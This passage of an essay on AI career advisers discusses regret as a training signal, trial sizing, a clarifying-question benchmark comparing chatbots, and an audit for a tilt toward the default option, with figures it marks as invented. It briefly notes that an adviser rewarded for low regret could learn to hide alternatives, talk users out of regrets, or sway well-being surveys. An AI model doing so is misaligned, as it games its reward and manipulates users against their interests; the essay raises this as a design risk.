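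The analysis can reintroduce a bias toward the default. A developer who keeps telling people to stay unless the trial shows a statistically significant benefit from switching puts the burden of proof on change. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a trial of a drug combination, 19 of 99 treated patients died, compared with 25 of 100 who received only standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial's report concluded that the drugs had shown no benefit.

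*Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) proposed making a trial just large enough to keep the largest possible regret below a chosen limit. Manski and Tetenov later applied this to a melanoma trial with 1,939 patients. Its designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which meant an expected loss of 0.85 points. A trial with 488 patients could have kept the loss within 0.85 points, under a measure of welfare that also counted a common side effect.

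By the same reasoning, a 20% chance of missing a difference of 0.12 standard deviations is an expected loss of 0.024 standard deviations. A developer that adopts whichever advice did better needs only about 100 people per group to keep its expected loss within that limit. But 0.024 is a large loss for a product with millions of users, so the bigger trial is still worth running. With 1,090 people per group and no significance test, the largest expected loss falls to about 0.007.

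Well-being is a better outcome measure for such a trial than regret. Even with randomized advice, users who were told not to make a change won't know what they missed. Levitt also suggests that some people followed the coin toss because giving up control spared them regret, so regret after random advice may be unusually low.

Like Levitt's estimate, the result would apply only to people whom the recommendation could sway. Users also have to know that chance picked the recommendation, which may make them less likely to follow it. And an average near zero could mean that switching makes no difference, or that it helps half of these people and hurts the other half.

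### Calculating formal regret

Developers could compare the adviser's results with those of a reference policy, a standard way of advising used as a benchmark, instead of asking people about their feelings. Minimizing average formal regret is the same as maximizing average utility, so this method amounts to rewarding estimated welfare. Missing feedback and the action effect then no longer bias the signal, provided the estimates don't come from regret reports.

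For example, RegretBench, the benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, tests how well chatbots ask clarifying questions. A simulated user asks something ambiguous, such as where Fort Amsterdam is, when several forts have that name. The chatbot earns 1 point for working out which one the user means, and loses points for long messages and unhelpful questions. The chatbot's regret is a reference planner's score minus its own.

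| | GPT 4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.6584 | 0.6586 |
| Regret | 0.3373 | 0.3395 |
| Regret as a share of what asking questions could gain | 0.5823 | 0.5625 |

Gemini has the higher score, so it would have the lower regret if both models were measured against the same standard, but its regret is higher. Adding each model's score to its regret gives the reference planner's average, which was 0.9957 in the comparison with GPT 4.1 and 0.9981 in the comparison with Gemini. Dividing regret by the planner's advantage over answering immediately, as in the last row, puts Gemini ahead. The gaps are tiny, but the ranking depends on the choice of reference.

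The weight given to a user's time matters far more. K2-Think V2 identified the right meaning 74% of the time and Qwen 3.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, 71%. Yet K2-Think's regret was 5.23 and Qwen's was 0.43, mainly because K2-Think wrote so much. The researchers note that high-stakes uses may justify more questions. So far they have used RegretBench only for testing and leave training on its reward to future work.

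A reference for career advice would be much harder to build, because nobody has a list of right answers. If the reference in the two-job example used a 45% chance that the new job suits the user, instead of 60%, switching would score 47 points, below the 50 for staying. The adviser would then be marked down for rightly recommending the switch. A developer who built the reference from conventional career advice would bring back the preference for convention, even without surveying anyone.

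### Regret as an alarm or a limit

A developer could also train the adviser on a measure of welfare instead of rewarding low regret, and use regret only to find conversations that deserve a closer look. This weakens the incentive to hide alternatives or talk users out of their regrets, because lower regret no longer raises the adviser's reward. Sharma and colleagues used regret this way when they treated users' remorse over messages drafted by Claude as evidence of harm.

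This requires a welfare measure, which regret was supposed to replace. The obvious candidate is users' answers to repeated questions about their well-being, but one decision has little effect on those answers, and an adviser could learn to influence them too.

Using regret as an alarm also misses people who don't know anything went wrong, including users with false beliefs and users who stayed in the wrong job. If most alarms come from people who acted, and the developer fixes only the problems that trigger alarms, those manual fixes will gradually make the adviser more cautious.

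With a limit on regret, the adviser instead recommends whatever is best for the user's estimated welfare, as long as the expected regret stays below a maximum. Average reported regret in the two-job example was 12 points after switching and 4.5 after staying, so the adviser recommends switching if the maximum is 15. If the maximum is 10, it recommends staying, as it would if it were minimizing regret. If the developer applies the maximum of 15 to formal regret instead, it rules out staying, which has a formal regret of 18. Uğurel and Yabe's simulated travel recommender, which limited formal regret, also did best with a loose limit. A developer could reasonably use a limit to block only options that carry a real chance of severe and lasting regret.

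### An audit for the tilt

Whichever method developers use, they should check whether the advice still favours the default, which three comparisons would show. No one appears to have run these comparisons on an AI adviser, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose 1,000 users each have a job and an offer of another, and by the best available estimates, 450 of them would do better to switch. The adviser tells 200 users to switch, which is right for 180 of them and wrong for 20. Suppose also that each wrong recommendation leaves the user 10 points worse off, and that the outcome of each new job has a standard deviation of 29 points, while the outcome of the current job is certain.

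| Measure | The adviser's recommendations | Recommendations with the highest estimated welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Share told to keep the default | 80% | 55% |
| Average spread of outcomes recommended | 6 points | 13 points |
| Value forgone by users told to stay | 2,700 points | 0 |
| Value forgone by users told to switch | 200 points | 0 |

The 25-point gap in the first row shows the tilt toward the default, and the third row shows its consequences. The spread shows whether the adviser avoids risk as well as change. Some users can't afford a loss, so a narrow spread isn't always a fault, and the estimates must account for users' savings and obligations. The last row checks for the opposite error, because without it an adviser could pass the audit by telling everyone to leave.

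The developer should report these figures separately for contented and unhappy users, because an adviser that holds back contented users and pushes out unhappy ones could have an overall gap of zero.

The estimates should come from randomized trials where possible, and never from the adviser being audited. Errors in the estimates can make advice look tilted when it isn't. Suppose two jobs are equally good, but the estimate is equally likely to put the new one 10 points ahead or 10 points behind. Advice to stay then appears to forgo 5 points per user on average, although it forgoes nothing. To avoid this, the auditor can use half of the data to decide which option looks better and the other half to measure by how much.

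An easier check, which needs no estimates of welfare, is to apply Lee and colleagues' method and swap which of the two jobs the user holds. Switching jobs can be expensive or disruptive, which can justify a different answer, so the auditor should state that it would be neither for her. If the adviser still recommends whichever job she has, it is favouring the default.
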